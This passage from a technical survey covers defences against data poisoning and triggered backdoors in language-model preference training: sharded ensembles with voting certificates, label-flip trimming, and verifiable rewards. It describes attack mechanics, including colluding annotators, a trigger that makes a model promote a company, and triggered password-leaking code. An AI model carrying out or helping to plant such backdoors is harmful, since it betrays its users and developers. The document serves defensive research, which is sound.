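| 73% | 7,300 | 8,700 |

On contested pairs, majority voting makes the attack slightly stronger. The slope of $3q^2-2q^3$ is $6q(1-q)$, which exceeds 1 when $q$ is between 21% and 79%, so in that range the vote amplifies any shift in opinion. It also inflates an honest 73% preference to 82%, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts the reward gap at 1.5 instead of 1. Keeping all three votes as separate records avoids this distortion, but the colluders' share of the records stays at 1%. Repeated labels are therefore most useful for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a response explains how to build a weapon.

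All of this depends on assigning pairs to annotators at random. If annotators choose their own tasks, two colluding accounts can take the same pairs and win the majority on each one. If they cast 1% of three million votes, they would decide 15,000 pairs.

### Training many models and letting them vote

Another approach allows for some false records and limits the effect of each. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) analyses a method called Deep Partition Aggregation. A hash function, which computes a fixed number from a record's contents, sorts the records into separate shards. The developer trains one model on each shard, and the models vote on every answer.

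Adding or removing a record affects only one shard, so it changes at most one vote. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two. If the winning answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, then $k$ changes to the dataset can't alter the outcome as long as

$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1.$$

A flipped label may count as two changes, because the altered record can land in a different shard.

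This certificate avoids several problems from earlier sections because it needs no list of features or coverage condition and applies to one exact prompt instead of an average. If a user types a trigger and the vote passes the test, every dataset within $k$ changes of the training dataset would have produced the same answer. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made at most $k$ changes. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to compute the certificate when the prompt arrives, because a certificate for the same prompt without the trigger doesn't cover the prompt with it.

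The main drawback is that each model trains on less data. Certifying an answer against 250 changes takes at least 501 shards, which leaves each model about 2,000 of a million comparisons. If a useful model needs 10,000, there can be only 100 shards, and the certificate covers at most 49 changes. Wang and colleagues conjecture that no defence can do much better. They argue that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean records to get an answer right, a dataset of $N$ records can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones, because a random sample of $n$ records would then contain about one poisoned record on average. They prove this for several simple classification problems. If the conjecture holds generally, improving the certificate requires models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues pursued this by using altered copies of training images, which doubled the certified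 number of changes on one image dataset and tripled it on another at similar accuracy.

### Certificates for free text

Voting works best when there is a short list of possible answers. Two models may refuse a request in different words, and their refusals then count as votes for different answers. Voting on one token at a time keeps the options comparable, but each vote depends on the earlier tokens, so an attacker who changes an early token can change everything after it.

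Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify each token of a response in turn and take the smallest certificate. They also distinguish between preventing any change to a response and preventing a particular harmful response. Suppose that 12 of 20 models begin with "Sorry", six with "I" and two with "Sure", and that each change to the dataset can switch one model's vote. Three changes could bring "I" level with "Sorry", so the first word is certified against two. Bringing "Sure" level would take five, so the certificate against that word covers four.

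Their largest certificates come from a task with short answers. They split 50,000 examples of software agents calling tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate only rules out poisoning as the cause. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require more hardware.

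The certificates for preference data are much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's dataset into 20 shards, which limits the certificate to nine changes to the data, and trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with DPO. Under the basic voting rule, they could guarantee that, on average, about the first six tokens of a response would stay the same after one change. After nine changes, the guarantee covered less than one token. Guarantees against a specific harmful response covered 20 to 25 tokens after one change and eight or nine tokens after nine changes.

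A version that certifies 100 prompts together kept the second kind of guarantee above 21 tokens with nine changes. It does better because an attacker has to use the same few records against many prompts. But it guarantees only that a certain share of the prompts is safe, which may not help against an attacker who wants a backdoor on a single prompt.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning is more secure than DPO. Their evidence is weak because the fine-tuning test had 25 times as many shards as the DPO test and a much easier kind of answer to certify. The certificates also cover only the stage that the developer splits into shards. If every model in the ensemble starts from the same poisoned reference model, they can all inherit its backdoor and vote for the backdoored output.

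### Does discarding data help?

A developer could also train a single model on a random part of the data. If 250 of a million records are poisoned and the developer keeps 100,000 records, about 25 poisoned ones remain. Discarding data therefore helps defend against an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned records, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who expects this defense has to supply ten times as many poisoned records, but the developer loses 90% of the data.

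Subsampling doesn't help against an attack that needs a certain share of the data, because the attacker's share stays the same on average. It also leaves the learner with fewer honest records, which makes its bound worse. Nobody seems to have tested whether attacks that use triggered preference data need a certain share.

Splitting the data into shards spreads out the poisoned records without discarding any data. With 501 shards, 250 poisoned records average about half a record per shard. The certificate has to cover the worst case, in which a single record controls a model's vote. If each model actually needs 50 poisoned records to learn a backdoor, an attacker needs at least 12,550 to control a majority, so the real protection may be far greater than the certified amount.

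### Proving that no set of flips is enough

Yang and colleagues also offer a certificate that doesn't change how the developer trains. To reach a target model, an attacker has to choose flips whose fixed gradient shifts add up to $-g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is again the gradient of the clean loss at that model. Let $B$ be the length of the longest shift, and let $\mu$ be the greatest similarity between the directions of any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if

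$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the largest possible squared length of a sum of $K$ shifts. The squared length of the sum expands into the squared lengths of the $K$ shifts, at most $B^2$ each, and $K(K-1)$ cross terms, at most $\mu B^2$ each.

For the hundred goldfish votes, all the shifts are parallel, $B$ is 1 and $\|g^\dagger\|$ is 46. The certificate rules out every attack with 45 flips or fewer, so an attack needs at least 46, which matches the earlier count. With the same $g^\dagger$ and $\mu=0.1$, it would rule out attacks with up to 141 flips. Real datasets are unlikely to get much of this benefit, because $\mu$ is a maximum over all pairs of records and two comparisons with the same feature difference are enough to push it to 1.

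The certificate has other limits. It covers only one target model, and an attacker may accept many other harmful ones. It requires the gradient on clean data, which a developer with poisoned data doesn't have. It also applies only to log-linear policies, because the shifts change as a neural network trains.

### Random flips, targeted flips and triggers

Yang, Xu and Lai have since used these fixed shifts to build a defence. Their method, described in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), removes the $K$ pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most, without trying to identify the false labels. Up to $K$ flips among the remaining pairs can then shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $N$ is the original number of pairs and $\delta$ is the largest shift any remaining pair could cause. The developer must again supply an upper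 limit on the number of flips.

They tested it on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts, using a log-linear policy. They flipped 30% of the labels, choosing them at random, by greatest possible impact, or with their own algorithm for steering the model towards a chosen target. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained on clean labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate responses. Robust DPO is Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random noise, and WDPO handles differences between training data and later use.

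| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming plus a penalty on drift | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips but by far the worst against targeted ones, where it led to almost four times as much damage as using no defence. Trimming worked when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Only 42% of the targeted attack's flips were among those pairs, and trimming then did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. WDPO looks the most reliable, but it ended up about 0.1 away from the clean model even with no flipped labels. It may be stable only because it learns less from all labels, correct or flipped.

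None of these attacks used a trigger. *TPO* (2026) also tests robust losses on random flips and on flips chosen by reward margin, at rates of 10% to 40%. It measures average accuracy, which a backdoor would barely affect. Nobody seems to have published a test of trimming, uncertainty weighting or robust DPO against a triggered backdoor in a language model's preference data.

Such a test might find that trimming the worst-fitting records discards honest dissenting votes and keeps the poison, as it would in the earlier toy model. There, eight records with an invented trigger made the reward model score the disobedient poem higher by 1 whenever the trigger appeared. The fitted model gives each poisoned label a probability of 73%, while it gives an honest vote for the disobedient poem on an ordinary prompt a probability of 27%.

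Uncertainty weighting should do better, because the trigger is a direction with no earlier data. With the weights from the earlier example, where a first comparison in a new direction counts for 1% of a vote, 250 poisoned records would count for about 2.6 votes. In the toy model, the disobedient poem would then have a 54% chance of winning after the trigger, instead of 98%. But the method would be just as slow to learn a legitimate new cue, and it works only if the trigger is on the list of features.

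### A defence tried on a real backdoor

Ghitu and Wicker tested their ensemble on a triggered backdoor. They used the attack from *PoisonBench* to poison about 10% of the preference data, so that the question "What do you think?" would prompt the model to mention a chosen company, person or topic. In the worst case, the trigger made a single model trained on all the data mention Tesla more often, by 48.9 percentage points. With 20 models voting on each token, the increase was 5.7 points. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two sampling temperatures.

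The certificate can't explain this result. It covers at most nine changes, and with a tenth of the data poisoned, every shard contained plenty of poisoned data. One likely reason is that a name has to win a majority at a particular point in the text, which is difficult if each model produces it only some of the time and in different places. Training time may also matter. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each member of the ensemble for only 250, so the members may not have learned the backdoor as well. Ghitu and Wicker report no results for a single model trained for 250 steps, which would help separate these explanations. A backdoor that worked every time in every shard would probably still win the vote.

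Another option is to filter the data before training. Shi and colleagues also used their safety scores this way, and removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward model's safety score. Such a filter might catch a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's, because its records label harmful responses as preferred whatever the trigger is. But Shi and colleagues tested their filter on ordinary noisy data, and it would probably miss poison that looks harmless, such as a mention of Tesla.

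Accepting a dataset because it improves benchmark scores is risky. Wu and colleagues designed their poisoned data to raise those scores, and the scores still rose when they used DPO. When the attacker also controlled the benchmark and put the same cue in the training and test questions, scores on two benchmarks exceeded 99%.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a developer can avoid false preference labels by having a program score the responses instead, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known answer. Sanderson and colleagues discuss group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm often used with such scores. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours those that score higher than the others in the group. No outsider supplies a preference label, so $C$ is zero for that stage.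 Sanderson and colleagues note an exception for decentralised training, where untrusted computers generate the responses and can tamper with them.

The protection comes from the fixed rule, not from GRPO, which also works with a learned reward model. It covers only what the rule can check. A program can check whether every sentence of the goldfish poem starts with g, but not whether the poem is good or an answer is kind. Somebody also has to write the tests and answer keys, and an attacker who edits a widely used answer key may do more damage than one who flips a single label.

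Earlier training stages remain exposed. Suppose poisoned fine-tuning data has taught a model to write password-leaking code when the prompt contains a trigger. If the tests check only whether the code runs correctly, leaking passwords doesn't change the reward. The reward factor in the earlier formula for the best policy is then 1, so training doesn't change the odds of a leak. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on clean coding tasks left the remaining backdoors almost unchanged. To remove the behaviour, the developer would have to add a test for leaked passwords and run it on prompts that contain the trigger.
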